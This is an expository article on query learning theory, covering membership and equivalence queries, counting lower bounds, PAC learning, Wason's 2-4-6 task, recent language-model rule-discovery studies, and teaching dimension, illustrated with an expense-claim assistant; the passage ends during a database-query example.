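# What query learning theory implies about learning intended behavior from yes/no judgments

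## Rules, questions and answers

Query learning theory studies mathematically how many questions a learner must ask to learn a hidden rule. It is part of computational learning theory, the branch of computer science that deals with what machines can learn and how much data and computation they need. A person has a rule that sorts cases into "yes" and "no". The learner cannot inspect the rule and can learn it only from the answers to its questions. An agent is in this position when it has to work out what somebody wants from approvals and refusals, or from tests that its work passes or fails.

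The theory developed in the 1980s. Ehud Shapiro built a debugging system that located faults in a program by asking the programmer whether particular results were right. *A Theory of the Learnable* (Valiant, 1984) gave a mathematical definition of learning from examples and yes/no questions. In 1987, Dana Angluin published an algorithm that learns regular languages (the text patterns that a machine with finite memory can recognize) by asking questions. *Queries and Concept Learning* (Angluin, 1988) defined and compared the main types of question.

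Suppose a manager approves or refuses expense claims, and an assistant, human or software, has to learn to do it for her. The assistant can ask her for the rule, which sometimes works, but people follow many rules that they cannot state. Valiant gives the example of recognizing a table, which nearly everyone can do, though hardly anyone can say what procedure they use. Similarly, the manager may recognize a bad claim but be unable to say much about what makes it bad.

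A case is one possible claim, including its amount, its purpose and whether it has a receipt. The intended rule is the one the manager has in mind, treated as a function that labels every possible case yes or no. The rule class is the set of rules the assistant considers possible before asking anything. An oracle is whatever answers the questions. Here it is the manager, but Valiant also allowed it to be a database of past observations or a deduction system.

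### What the learner can ask

A membership query is a question about one case, such as whether you would approve an $80 taxi fare without a receipt. The answer is yes or no, which is one bit of information.

In an equivalence query, the learner proposes a whole rule, such as "approve everything up to $100 and nothing above it", and asks the oracle whether it is the intended one. A "yes" ends the search, while a "no" comes with a counterexample, a case on which the proposed rule and the intended rule disagree. The manager might point to a $90 dinner without a receipt, which the proposed rule allows and she would refuse, or to a $120 train ticket, which the proposed rule excludes and she would approve. Angluin lets the oracle return any counterexample, and a learning method counts as successful only if it works whichever one the oracle picks, however uninstructive.

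A restricted equivalence query is an equivalence query answered only "yes" or "no", without a counterexample. A "no" rules out only the candidate that was proposed, so learning this way can take a very large number of queries.

These questions require different amounts of work from the person answering. The manager can judge a taxi fare by considering that one claim, but to judge a written policy she has to think through every claim it would allow or exclude and notice any she would have decided differently. Angluin thought it might be unreasonable to expect a human expert to answer equivalence queries correctly, and proposed a substitute based on random checks, described below.

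### Ruling out rules

Suppose the assistant starts with only four rules in the class. The table gives the answer that each rule implies for three possible claims.

| Rule | $30, no receipt | $80, no receipt | $300, with receipt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to $50 | yes | no | no |
| Up to $100 | yes | yes | no |
| Up to $100, receipt required | no | no | no |
| Any amount, receipt required | no | no | yes |

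The assistant first asks about the $30 claim without a receipt. If the manager approves it, her answer eliminates both rules that require a receipt, and asking about the $80 claim distinguishes the other two. If she refuses, her answer eliminates the two plain limits, and asking about the $300 claim distinguishes the rules that require a receipt. Two questions are enough either way, but the second depends on the answer to the first.

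The version space is the set of rules that agree with every answer so far. It starts as the whole class, and in this theory an answer only removes the rules that disagree with it. A question on which all the remaining rules agree is wasted, since the learner could have predicted the answer.

### How many questions at least

No method can be sure of identifying the right rule in a class of N rules with fewer than log₂ N yes/no questions. A given method always starts with the same question and chooses each later question based only on the answers so far, so k questions can produce at most 2^k different sequences of answers. If two rules produced the same sequence, the learner would give the same output for both and be wrong about one of them. Each of the N rules therefore needs its own sequence, so 2^k must be at least N.

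*Exact Learning from an Honest Teacher That Answers Membership Queries* (Bshouty, 2017) states this bound for every class of yes/no rules. It adds that a learner that chooses its questions partly at random, and needs to be right only three times in four, must still ask at least log₂ N − 1 questions. The bound does not apply to equivalence queries with counterexamples, because a counterexample picks out one case among many and can therefore provide far more than one bit of information.

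A practical case of this argument is older than the theory. During the Second World War, the United States Public Health Service wanted to find which men called up for service had syphilis, but testing each man was costly. Bshouty recounts a solution that goes back to a 1943 paper by Robert Dorfman, which was to mix blood from several men and test the mixture once. The result is positive if at least one of them is infected. Each pooled test is a membership query, and the hidden rule is the set of infected men. With 100,000 men of whom 10 are infected, there are about 2^144.3 possible sets, so no scheme can guarantee an answer in fewer than 145 tests. Testing the men one by one could take nearly 100,000. When at most d of n men are infected, the best schemes that adapt to earlier results need a number of tests proportional to d log n, so the counting bound is close to the number of tests needed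 for this problem.

The same arithmetic explains why the learner needs a restricted rule class. If each expense claim is described by ten yes/no features, there are 1,024 different claims. If any labeling of them might be the manager's rule, the class has 2^1024 members and the bound is 1,024 questions, one for every claim. The assistant then learns nothing about one claim from an answer about another. The learner can generalize from a few answers to many cases only if it has excluded most of the conceivable rules before it starts.

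### A spending limit in 20 questions

For some classes the learner can reach the bound exactly. Suppose the assistant knows that the manager approves every claim up to some limit and refuses every claim above it. Suppose it also knows that the limit is a whole number of cents between $0.00 and $10,485.75. There are 1,048,576 (2^20) possible limits, so the assistant needs at least 20 questions.

Binary search needs only that. The assistant first asks about a claim for $5,242.88, the middle of the range. A "yes" means the limit is at least that much, and a "no" means it is lower. Either answer leaves exactly 524,288 possible limits. The assistant then asks about the middle of the remaining range.

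Say the true limit is $75.00. The manager refuses claims of $5,242.88, $2,621.44, $1,310.72, $655.36, $327.68, $163.84 and $81.92. After these seven questions, the limit must be below $81.92, which leaves 8,192 possibilities. She approves $40.96, $61.44 and $71.68, then refuses $76.80. In the last three questions, she approves $75.00, then refuses $75.02 and $75.01. Only one possible limit remains after the twentieth answer. Doubling the range would require one more question.

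Conveniently, the surviving limits always form an unbroken range, so the assistant can store two numbers instead of writing down a million rules. Angluin notes that in most domains an explicit list of the surviving candidates is infeasible. Because the limits are ordered, there is also always a claim on which half the survivors disagree with the other half. Some classes of rules have no such claim, and learning them can take close to N membership queries.

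### Exactly right and approximately right

The search for the spending limit ended in exact identification, meaning the learner halts with a rule that agrees with the intended one on every case. Query complexity, the usual measure of efficiency, is the number of questions needed for exact identification in the worst case.

Exact identification tells the assistant which claims a manager would approve, but not necessarily why. One manager may set a $75 limit because the petty cash box holds that much, and another because a larger claim means filling in a form. They make the same decision on every claim, so no series of questions about claims can tell them apart. This is not a failure under the theory, since Bshouty's definition requires only a function logically equivalent to the target. But if somebody puts $200 in the box, the first manager starts approving $90 claims and the second does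 not. If the assistant had included the contents of the box in the case, the managers' rules would have been two different functions, and one question about a $90 claim with $200 in the box would have separated them. A learner can therefore discover a reason through such questions only so far as it changes the answer to some case the learner is able to pose. Angluin left the "reasons" that a human expert might offer alongside an answer as a subject for further research.

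A weaker standard than exactness is often the sensible one. Servedio (2025), in *The Probably Approximately Correct Learning Model in Computational Learning Theory*, points out that getting a rule exactly right may require seeing every possible case, just to exclude rare exceptions. PAC identification (for "probably approximately correct"), which goes back to Valiant, gives up that demand. Cases arrive at random from some distribution D, each with its correct label. The learner chooses two small numbers, ε and δ, and must output a rule h that satisfies

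Pr[h(x) ≠ f(x)] ≤ ε

with probability at least 1 − δ. Here f is the intended rule and x is a fresh case drawn from D. The ε allows for rare cases that the learner gets wrong, the δ for an unlucky sample.

Angluin uses random checks like these in place of equivalence queries. The assistant draws claims at random from the incoming pile, has the manager decide each one, and compares her decisions with the candidate rule, so she never has to endorse a written policy. Any disagreement is a counterexample. If there is none, the assistant accepts the candidate. A rule that is wrong on more than 5% of claims has less than a 1% chance of passing 90 checks, because 0.95^90 is about 0.0099. After each failed candidate, the assistant checks the next one on somewhat more claims, which keeps the total risk of accepting a bad rule below the chosen δ.

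However, a rule can meet the guarantee and still get rare cases wrong. If one claim in a thousand is for more than $5,000, a rule with an error of 1% may decide all of them wrongly, and they may be the claims the company cares about most. The guarantee also holds only for the distribution that supplied the sample. Servedio compares this to an animal that has learned which plants are good to eat in the savannah and then finds itself in a rain forest. Similarly, if an assistant is trained on the sales team's claims, the guarantee doesn't extend to the engineers' claims.

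### What the results take for granted

The neat result of 20 questions depends on three assumptions, and real feedback often breaks them.

The intended rule has to be in the class. Servedio calls this a promise made to the learner, and it is easy to break by accident. Suppose the manager approves claims up to $100 with a receipt, except for alcohol. None of the four rules in the table mentions alcohol. If the assistant asks its two questions about taxis and hotels, it will settle on "up to $100, receipt required" and won't be able to detect the mistake from the answers. A larger class would be safer but takes more questions, and in the extreme case the learner must ask about everything.

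The answers also have to be correct. If the manager with the $75 limit misreads the first claim and approves $5,242.88 when she meant to refuse it, all limits below that amount leave the version space, including the true one. She correctly refuses the other 19 claims, and the search ends at a limit of $5,242.88. The assistant has no reason to suspect an error, since that limit fits every answer it received. With more questions, the version space may become empty, which would show that either an answer was wrong or the class never contained the intended rule. Angluin expected errors in any practical setting, some random and some from the consistent ignorance or bias of the person answering.

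Finally, the learner has to be able to ask about every case and get an answer. The two rules in the table that require a receipt differ only on claims above $100 that include a receipt. If such claims go straight to the finance director, and the manager has never had to form a view on them, the assistant cannot tell the two rules apart by asking her. Sometimes the learner cannot pose the question. Angluin gives the example of a system that learns to recognize tumors from X-rays. It may have identified which combination of features it needs a doctor to judge, but be unable to produce a realistic image that shows them.

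## The 2-4-6 task: which cases people and language models ask about

The assistant found the spending limit in 20 questions because each claim it asked about halved the number of possible limits. A learner that picks its cases badly can ask far more questions and still end up with the wrong rule. The best-known evidence that people pick cases badly comes from Peter Wason, a psychologist at University College London.

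Wason (1960), in *On the failure to eliminate hypotheses in a conceptual task*, told 29 psychology students that the numbers 2, 4, 6 fitted a simple rule he had in mind about how three numbers relate. The rule was "any three numbers in increasing order", and the students had to discover it by writing down other sets of three numbers (triples), each with a reason for choosing it. Wason told them whether each triple fitted. A student who felt highly confident announced a rule. If it was wrong, Wason said so and the student carried on, for up to 45 minutes.

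In query learning terms, each triple was a membership query, and each announced rule was a restricted equivalence query because Wason gave no counterexample when he rejected a rule.

Six students gave the right rule in their first announcement, 22 gave a wrong one, and one never announced a rule. The 22 had tried 3.7 triples on average, compared with 8 for the six. Fifteen of the 22 had tried no triples that conflicted with the reasons they had written down. Most of the wrong rules were narrower versions of the right one, such as numbers going up in twos.

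One student tried 8-10-12, 14-16-18, 20-22-24 and 1-3-5, heard "yes" four times, and announced that each number is two more than the last. After Wason rejected this, she tried 2-6-10 and 1-50-99 and announced that the middle number is the average of the other two. Her third and fourth announcements were variations on equal spacing. She tried an unequally spaced triple, 1-4-9, only after these four announcements, and her fifth was correct.

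The rejections helped, since ten of the 13 students who made exactly one wrong announcement got the rule right at their next attempt. But Wason points out that in real life no authority rules on our conclusions. If the experiment had ended at the first announcement, 22 students would have left confident in a wrong rule, even though every answer they had received was correct.

### Why more yeses may not help

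Suppose a student is considering four rules, all of which allow 2-4-6, and believes the first one. The table shows which of five other triples each rule allows.

| Rule | 8-10-12 | 4-10-20 | 1-3-5 | 1-2-9 | 6-4-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rising even numbers | yes | yes | no | no | no |
| Numbers rising by two | yes | no | yes | no | no |
| Even numbers in any order | yes | yes | no | no | yes |
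| Any rising numbers (intended) | yes | yes | yes | yes | no |

The student tries 8-10-12 and hears "yes", which leaves all four rules in the version space. The student then tries 4-10-20 and hears "yes" again, which removes "numbers rising by two". More triples of rising even numbers can't remove any of the three remaining rules, because all three allow every such triple and the answer will always be "yes".

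This happens whenever the intended rule allows everything that the believed rule allows. To refute the belief, the student needs a triple that the believed rule forbids and the intended rule allows, such as 1-2-9. A triple that breaks both rules, such as 6-4-2, doesn't refute it, because the answer is "no", as a student who believes the rule is rising even numbers would predict.

A student who considered all four rules would need only two questions, as with the four expense rules. The student would ask about 1-3-5 first, then about 1-2-9 after a "yes" or 6-4-2 after a "no".

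### When it makes sense to look for a yes

Many psychologists took results like Wason's as evidence of a "confirmation bias". In *Confirmation, Disconfirmation, and Information in Hypothesis Testing*, Klayman and Ha (1987) replied that psychologists were using this label for two different habits: testing cases that you expect to get a "yes", which they call positive testing, and avoiding cases that might prove you wrong. In Wason's task, positive testing also avoids those cases, because he designed it so that any triple that fits an obvious guess also fits the intended rule. With other rules, a positive test may be the only way to discover a mistake.

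Take the guess "numbers rising by two". Which test can expose the error depends on how the guess relates to the intended rule.

| Position of the guess | Intended rule | Testing an expected "yes" | Testing an expected "no" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inside the intended rule | Any rising numbers | Never exposes the error | 2-4-7 gets a "yes" |
| Overlapping it | Three even numbers | 1-3-5 gets a "no" | 4-6-2 gets a "yes" |
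| Around it | Consecutive even numbers, rising | 1-3-5 gets a "no" | Never exposes the error |

If the guess and the intended rule share no cases, every positive test exposes the error, though the starting example makes this unlikely in Wason's task. If they are identical, the guess is correct, but the learner cannot prove that without checking every case.

The expense assistant could run into the same problem. Suppose it passes on only the claims that it expects the manager to approve. Her refusals will correct its rule if the rule is too permissive, but if the rule is too strict, she will approve every claim she sees and never see the ones that would reveal the mistake.

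A learner does not know in advance which relation holds, but it may know roughly how common a "yes" is. Suppose that 10 of 1,000 cases fit the intended rule, that the guess also covers 10 cases, and that they share six. Four of the 10 cases inside the guess would then expose the error, so a random positive test has a 40% chance of doing so. Outside the guess, four of 990 cases would expose it, a chance of 0.4%. More generally, if the guess and the intended rule both cover a share p of all cases, the formula that Klayman and Ha derive reduces to

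z⁺ = z⁻ × (1 − p) / p

where z⁺ is the chance that a random positive test exposes an error and z⁻ is the chance that a random test of an expected "no" does. They argue that people usually investigate things that are rare, such as a disease, and positive testing is then a good default. When "yes" is common, the advantage reverses. If a manager approves 90% of claims and the assistant's rule approves about as many, testing an expected refusal is nine times as likely to expose an error.

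Rising triples are fairly rare too, at about one in six. Positive testing fails in Wason's task because the guess covers only a small part of the intended rule and nothing outside it, which makes z⁺ zero. The students' habit was reasonable in general, but they had no grounds for confidence after fewer than four triples, because they could not know whether their guess was about the right size.

Klayman and Ha also describe a version of the task that Tweney and colleagues ran in 1980. The experimenter called each triple DAX or MED instead of answering "yes" or "no". Rising triples were DAX and all others were MED. People ran even fewer tests of expected noes than usual, yet did much better. They treated DAX and MED as two rules to discover and ran positive tests on both. A positive test of a guess about MED can show that a guess about DAX is too narrow.

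### When people know what kind of rule to look for

Wason's students had to think of candidate rules as well as questions. The 33 university students in *Human Active Learning* (Castro, Kalish and colleagues, 2008) already knew the form of the rule. They saw pictures of alien eggs, ranging from spiky (0) to smooth (1). Spiky eggs mostly hatched snakes and smooth ones mostly hatched birds, and the students had to find the shape at which this changed. As with the spending limit, the only unknown was one threshold on a line.

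Fourteen students chose which egg to hatch next, 13 saw eggs that the computer picked at random, and six saw eggs that an efficient search algorithm picked. Everyone did five sessions of 45 eggs, with a new threshold in each session, and estimated the threshold after every third egg. The computer showed the wrong animal 0%, 5%, 10%, 20% or 40% of the time, depending on the session.

When every answer is correct, binary search reduces the error to at most 2^−(n+1) after n eggs, while with randomly chosen eggs the error shrinks only in proportion to 1/n. When some answers may be wrong, discarding half the range is unsafe, so the learner can instead keep a probability for every possible threshold and ask about the point with half the probability on each side. A slightly modified version of this method guarantees that the error shrinks at least as fast as e^(−λn), where a larger λ means faster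 learning.

| Share of wrong answers | 0% | 5% | 10% | 20% | 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| λ for students who chose their eggs | 0.031 | 0.042 | 0.037 | 0.030 | 0.005 |
| λ guaranteed for the algorithm | 0.347 | 0.166 | 0.112 | 0.053 | 0.005 |

With no wrong answers, the students' λ means they halved their error about every 22 eggs. The algorithm is guaranteed to halve it every two eggs, and plain binary search halves it with each egg. This comparison probably makes the students look worse than they were, because binary search gets within 0.06 of the threshold in four eggs, and 0.06 is about the smallest difference in shape that people could see. Someone who searched well at the start would have had little room to improve afterward.

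Students who picked their own eggs were still clearly more accurate than those who saw random ones when few answers were wrong, but this advantage disappeared at the highest error rates. The six students who watched the algorithm's choices did best when many answers were wrong. Castro and colleagues do not count this as learning, because nearly all of these students had noticed that the algorithm's choices closed in on the threshold and gave the latest egg as their estimate.

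### Language models looking for hidden rules

In *Failing to Falsify*, Jhaveri, GX-Chen and colleagues (2026) gave a version of Wason's task to 11 language model set-ups, which included some models both with and without written reasoning before each answer. Each set-up played 80 games. The starting triple always fitted at least four rules, and the model stated a guess before each of its 45 tests. Success ranged from 6% for Qwen3-8B without reasoning to 73% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. These rates are not comparable with Wason's six out of 29, because a game counted as a success if any of the model's guesses was the right rule. All 11 set-ups tried more triples that fitted their current guess than triples that broke it.

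Jhaveri and colleagues then changed the instructions. In one prompt they told the model to take a property of its last triple and try the opposite, and in another they used the DAX and MED labels. With these prompts, average success rose from 42% to 56% across the six set-ups with reasoning, but results were mixed without reasoning. Changing the prompt gives better evidence that the choice of tests matters than comparing models does, since stronger models might both test more widely and be better at everything else. Other factors matter too, because turning on reasoning raised Qwen3-32B's success rate from 33% to 41% even though the model then tried fewer triples that did not fit its guess.

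*FALSIFYBENCH* (Bertolazzi, Tentori and Bernardi, 2026) replaced the numbers with words. A model might see three vertebrates when the intended rule was "animals", and it had 20 turns to find the rule by proposing other sets of three. Twelve models played 100 games each. The best, GPT-5.2-Chat, solved 75%, and only 27% of its tests were positive, meaning that the proposed set fit its current guess. The best model without extended reasoning solved 41%, and models of this kind used mostly positive tests. The games were designed to favor tests where the model expected a no, and nearly every model's guess was narrower than the intended rule on more than half of the turns.

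Failed games also contained more guesses that only partly overlapped the intended rule. Some were about spelling, for example that all the words started with the same letter. GPT-5.2-Chat made at least one guess of this type in 92% of the games it lost. A model that makes such guesses is searching among the wrong kinds of rule, so choosing better tests would only partly help.

Knowing when to stop is also difficult. In *Can LLMs Play the Game of Science?*, Louapre (2026) had 12 models play a card game in which they had to discover a secret rule for which cards were allowed. Each model played each of 26 rules three times. GPT-5.2, at a high reasoning setting, solved 95% of its rounds, but after finding the right rule it waited 3.5 turns on average before committing to it. Other models committed too early. When models reported 80% confidence in a rule, they were often right only about 20% of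 the time. A learner with an explicit version space doesn't have this problem, because it can stop when only one rule remains.

Even with a complete list of candidates, models ask more questions than necessary. Dutta, Ramachandran and Sra (2026), in *Active Inference as Context Acquisition for AI Agents*, had seven models identify a hidden item, such as an animal, by asking about its listed yes/no attributes. There were 25 or 100 candidates, few enough to calculate the best possible strategy. For a set C of remaining candidates, the lowest expected number of further questions is

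Cost(C) = min over questions of [1 + (|C_yes|/|C|) · Cost(C_yes) + (|C_no|/|C|) · Cost(C_no)]

where C_yes and C_no are the candidates that remain after each answer, and the cost is zero once one candidate is left or no question can separate the rest. The models, which included GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, narrowed the list steadily but asked more questions than this optimum. They had no tools, so they had to keep track of the remaining candidates themselves. A short program could do that exactly, and an agent that can write and run code might close much of the gap.

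Current models would probably do better than the older ones in these four studies. But the newer Opus-5 still had trouble discovering rules in *Witness* (2026), a set of puzzle games with hidden rules. When Opus-5 was told the rules of eight games, it scored 97.8, which was 34.1 points higher than when it was given general advice of the same length. Since it could follow the rules almost perfectly, most of the points it lost without being told them came from not discovering them.

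### What a query bound assumes about the learner

The counting lower bound of log₂ N questions applies to every learner. *Investigating Advanced Reasoning of Large Language Models via Black-Box Environment Interaction* (2025) uses such bounds as baselines for models that must identify a hidden function. But a guarantee that a certain number of questions will be enough depends on how the learner chooses them.

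*Interactive Program Induction with Language Model Priors* (2026) makes this precise for a learner that starts with a probability for each rule. Suppose the learner initially gives the intended rule probability p, and each question is certain to provide at least γ bits of information. The minimum information from a question is −log₂ of the probability of the answer the learner considers more likely. Each correct answer multiplies the probability of the intended rule by at least 2^γ. Since a probability cannot exceed 1, the learner can ask at most log₂(1/p)/γ such questions.

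If p is one in a thousand and both answers are always equally likely, γ is 1 and the learner needs fewer than ten questions. If the learner is 99% sure of each answer in advance, γ is about 0.0145 and the limit rises to 687 questions. If the learner is certain of each answer, γ is zero and there is no limit on the number of questions. Many of the tests Wason's students chose were close to this, since the students expected a "yes" and got one. If the learner gives the intended rule zero probability at the start, no number of answers will lead to it.

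By the same theorem, such a learner ends up with the wrong rule exactly when a rule it initially considered more likely than the correct one fits every answer it received. For most of Wason's students, "numbers rising by two" or something similar was such a rule.

A bound on how many questions are enough therefore assumes that the learner has the intended rule among its candidates, looks for cases on which the remaining candidates disagree, and keeps track of which candidates each answer rules out. The person answering cannot tell from the number of questions whether the learner does these things. After 20 answers, an assistant may know the manager's limit to the cent, or it may have learned nothing because it asked only about small claims that every remaining limit would allow.

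## Yes/no answers about single cases: a hidden exception and a database query

In the search for the spending limit, each claim split the remaining candidates in half, but some rule classes have no case that does this. A learner may then still have to ask about nearly every case that exists, even if it tracks its candidates perfectly and never wastes a question.

### One yes among a million strings

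Suppose the intended rule allows exactly one string of n zeros and ones and forbids all the others, like a combination lock. The learner may ask about one string at a time. With n = 20 there are 1,048,576 strings and the same number of possible rules, as many as there were spending limits. The counting bound is again 20 questions. But Angluin proved that the learner needs 2^n − 1 questions in the worst case, which is 1,048,575 for n = 20.

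Her proof uses an imaginary adversary who answers the questions without choosing a string in advance and tries to keep the learner in doubt for as long as possible.

1. The adversary starts with a list of all 2^n strings.
2. Whenever the learner asks about a string, the adversary answers "no" and crosses that string off the list.
3. Every string still on the list fits all the answers, because each "no" was about some other string.
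4. Each question removes at most one string. After 2^n − 2 questions at least two are left, and whichever one the learner names, the hidden string could be another.

Having an honest person choose the string in advance doesn't help the learner. A learner that makes no random choices asks about the strings in a fixed order until it hears "yes". If the person chose the last string in that order, their answers are the same as the adversary's. A learner that asks in random order has no single worst string, but it still needs about 524,000 questions on average. Letting the learner propose a string as the whole rule doesn't help either, because the adversary can return that same string as the counterexample.

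The counting bound is so far off because it treats every answer as a full bit of information. If all strings are equally likely, the answer to the learner's first question is almost certainly "no", which provides about 1.4 millionths of a bit.

The same bound applies beyond artificial classes. Angluin shows that it holds for conjunctions, which are rules that require certain features to have certain values. "Has a receipt, is not for alcohol and is less than 30 days old" is a conjunction of three features. A conjunction that mentions every feature allows exactly one combination of them. The conjunctions over 20 features therefore include a combination lock for each of the 1,048,576 combinations.

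The difficulty disappears if the learner starts with one case that the conjunction allows. It can then change one feature at a time and ask about the result. A "no" means the rule depends on that feature, and a "yes" means it doesn't. After 20 questions the learner knows the whole conjunction. Wason gave his students such an example, 2-4-6. Without one, a learner may use nearly all its questions looking for the first "yes".

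### An ordinary rule with one exception

The same problem arises when a person follows a simple rule with one hidden exception. Suppose 20 yes/no features describe each expense claim. The manager approves claims with a receipt and refuses claims without one, except for one exact combination of the 20 features, which she would decide the other way. The assistant knows the rule and has to find the exception.

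The manager's decision differs from the ordinary rule for one claim out of 1,048,576. Each time her decision matches the rule, the assistant learns only that the claim it asked about is not the exception. The assistant is therefore looking for a single string again, and it needs 1,048,575 questions in the worst case.

That calculation assumes the assistant knows there is an exception. If there may be none, the class also contains the ordinary rule by itself. After 1,048,575 decisions that all match the ordinary rule, either the last claim is the exception or there isn't one, so the assistant has to ask about that claim too. To confirm that the manager's rule has no exception, it must therefore ask about all 2^n claims. Bshouty treats this as a separate problem from learning and calls it an identity test, in which the learner already has a rule and only has to decide whether the teacher's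 rule is the same.

One objection is that real exceptions are seldom this narrow. If the exception depends on only five of the 20 features, it covers one combination in 32. An assistant that asks about random combinations will then find it after 32 questions on average, and changing one feature at a time will show which five matter. If the assistant is instead sure that any exception is on a list of 100 suspicious claims, it needs to ask about only those 100. Both assumptions shrink the rule class before the first question. They are reasonable when the assistant knows something about how the manager's exceptions arose, but the answers cannot justify them, because checking all 100 suspicious claims gives no evidence about the million others.

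### Why random checks are cheap and can miss the exception

PAC identification of the hidden string is far easier. Angluin's method is to draw random strings with their correct labels. If one of them has the label "yes", the learner outputs that string, and otherwise it outputs any string that did not appear. A sample of

(2/ε) · (n ln 2 + ln(1/δ))

strings is enough. For n = 20, with ε and δ both at 1%, this is fewer than 3,700 strings.

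With probability at least 1 − δ, a sample of this size contains every string whose probability is above ε/2. If the hidden string is in the sample, the learner outputs the right rule. If not, the hidden string and the string the learner names each have probability at most ε/2. The learner's rule is wrong only on those two strings, so its error is at most ε.

With the expense claims, the assistant can do even less. It can accept the ordinary rule and check it on random claims. If all 459 claims it checks match, it can be 99% confident the rule is wrong on no more than 1% of claims. But if all combinations are equally common, a random sample of 459 claims has only about one chance in 2,300 of including the exception.

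The PAC guarantee holds here because a rule that is wrong on one claim in a million is an excellent approximation. But the guarantee would not protect the company from an employee who finds the one combination the assistant gets wrong and submits it every week.

### What a helpful teacher could show

Perhaps the learner would do better if somebody who knew the rule chose the cases. Goldman and Kearns (1992), in *On the Complexity of Teaching*, studied how many labeled cases a helpful teacher has to show. A teaching sequence for a rule is a set of labeled cases that fits this rule and no other rule in the class. The teaching dimension of the class C is the number of cases that the teacher needs for the hardest rule:

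TD(C) = max over rules c in C of (size of the smallest teaching sequence for c)

The teaching sequence must work for every learner that chooses a rule consistent with the examples. This prevents the teacher and learner from agreeing on a code, such as one where the first case shown stands for the number of the rule.

For conjunctions over n features, Goldman and Kearns prove that the teacher needs min(r + 2, n + 1) examples, where r is the number of features the rule mentions. For example, suppose there are 20 features and the rule is "has a receipt, is not for alcohol and is less than 30 days old". The teacher first shows two approved claims that have opposite values on the other 17 features, which proves that none of the 17 matter. The teacher then shows three refused claims, each breaking a different requirement and meeting the other two. Only one possible rule fits all five examples.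 A teacher never needs more than 21 examples for a conjunction over 20 features, but a learner without a teacher may need over a million questions to find the rule.

A learner needs at least as many membership queries as the teaching dimension. Once it has identified the rule, its questions and their answers form a teaching sequence, so it must have asked at least as many questions as there are examples in the shortest teaching sequence for that rule.

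The class with at most one exception has the largest teaching dimension possible for a class of its size. If there is an exception, the teacher only has to show that one case, but if there is none, the teacher has to show all 2^n cases, because each example rules out only one possible exception. A manager can tell the assistant in one sentence that there are no exceptions, but to prove it with examples she has to go through every claim.

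This difficulty comes entirely from the rule with no exceptions. Goldman and Kearns prove that removing it from the class reduces the teaching dimension from 2^n to 1. They also compare the teaching dimension with the Vapnik–Chervonenkis dimension, which is the largest number of cases that the rules in a class can label in every possible way. This dimension determines roughly how many random examples PAC identification needs. For the class of rules with at most one exception it is 1, because no rule has two exceptions.

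### Checking the majority vote

The teaching dimension does not explain why the hidden string is hard to find. A teacher can reveal the string with one example, so the teaching dimension is 1, but the learner needs 2^n − 1 questions because the answers can keep being "no". No rule in the class forbids every string, so the teaching dimension does not cover the labeling in which every answer is "no". *Generalized Teaching Dimensions and the Query Complexity of Learning* (Hegedüs, 1995) therefore extends the definition to labelings outside the class.

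For each labeling f of all the cases, whether or not f belongs to the class, there is a smallest set of cases on which at most one rule in the class agrees with f. The extended teaching dimension (ETD) is the size of the largest of these sets over all labelings.

For the hidden string, the hardest labeling is "no" to every case. After 2^n − 2 cases, two rules still agree with it, so the ETD is 2^n − 1. For spending limits, the ETD is only 2. If a labeling f approves every claim up to some amount and refuses every claim above it, only that limit agrees with f on both the largest approved claim and the smallest refused one. If f refuses some claim and approves a larger one, no limit agrees with f on both.

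Let Q be the number of membership queries that the best method needs in the worst case for a class of N rules. Then

ETD ≤ Q ≤ ETD · ⌈log₂ N⌉

where the brackets mean rounding up.

The lower bound follows from answering every question according to a labeling f that requires as many cases as the ETD. If the learner asks fewer questions than the ETD, at least two rules in the class agree with all the answers. The answers would be honest for either rule, so the learner cannot tell which one the person intends.

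For the upper bound, the learner repeatedly checks the majority vote of its version space.

1. For each case, it works out whether more than half of the remaining rules say "yes". The results form a labeling M, which may or may not be in the class.
2. By the definition of the ETD, there is a set of at most ETD cases on which at most one rule in the class agrees with M. The learner asks about those cases.
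3. If every answer agrees with M, only one rule can be left, and it is the intended one.
4. If an answer disagrees with M, it contradicts at least half of the remaining rules. The learner discards them and starts again from the first step.

The learner can halve N candidates at most ⌈log₂ N⌉ times before only one is left, and each halving takes at most ETD questions. For the spending limits, this gives an upper bound of 2 × 20 = 40 questions, although binary search needs only 20. For the hidden string, the learner's first guess is the majority vote, which is "no" to everything. The difficulty lies in checking that guess, which can take 1,048,575 questions, after which the learner has finished.

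This proof follows Balcázar, Castro and Guijarro, in *A New Abstract Combinatorial Dimension for Exact Learning via Queries*. They credit Goldman and Kearns with the teaching dimension and Hegedüs with its extension to every class. Lisa Hellerstein and colleagues proved that the ordinary teaching dimension is enough to characterize learning from membership queries if fixing a feature's value always produces another rule in the class. They also found the corresponding measure for learners that can also ask equivalence queries. *A Survey of Quantum Learning Theory* (2017) traces the extended measure to a 1983 work by Moshkov and gives a slightly better upper bound, proportional to ETD · log N / log ETD.

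In *Uniform Characterizations of Polynomial-query Learnabilities*, Hayashi, Matsumoto and colleagues describe the same obstacle in terms of individual questions. They call a question good if either answer eliminates at least a certain share of the candidates. If the learner knows how long a description the intended rule needs, a polynomial number of questions (one that grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the problem) is enough exactly when every group of two or more candidates has a reasonably good question. For the hidden string, a "no" to the first question eliminates only one candidate in a million. If the learner doesn't know this description length, it must also be able to confirm that the rule it has found is correct.

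### A database query from boxes of chocolates

A designer who wants to learn intentions from yes/no answers can therefore look for a class of rules for which good questions always exist. Abouzied, Angluin and colleagues (2013) did this for database queries in *Learning and Verifying Quantified Boolean Queries by Example*. They studied queries about whole sets of things, with conditions such as "every" and "at least one". People find these queries very hard to write. In an earlier system called DataPlay, users corrected such a query by marking results as right or wrong, and preferred this to writing the query themselves.

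Their running example is a customer who wants a box of chocolates. She first names the properties that matter to her, such as being dark, having a filling and coming from Madagascar. Her intended query might require every chocolate in the box to be dark and at least one to both have a filling and come from Madagascar. The software shows her a box, and she says whether it is what she wants. Each box is a case, and her query is the intended rule.

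If her query could be anything at all, the software would have to show her every possible box. Three yes/no properties define eight kinds of chocolate. A box may or may not contain each kind, so there are 2^8 = 256 different boxes, ignoring how many of each kind it holds. Any way of accepting some boxes and refusing others is a possible query, so there are about 10^77 queries, and identifying hers takes 256 questions. In general, n properties require 2^(2^n) questions, which is more than four billion for five properties.

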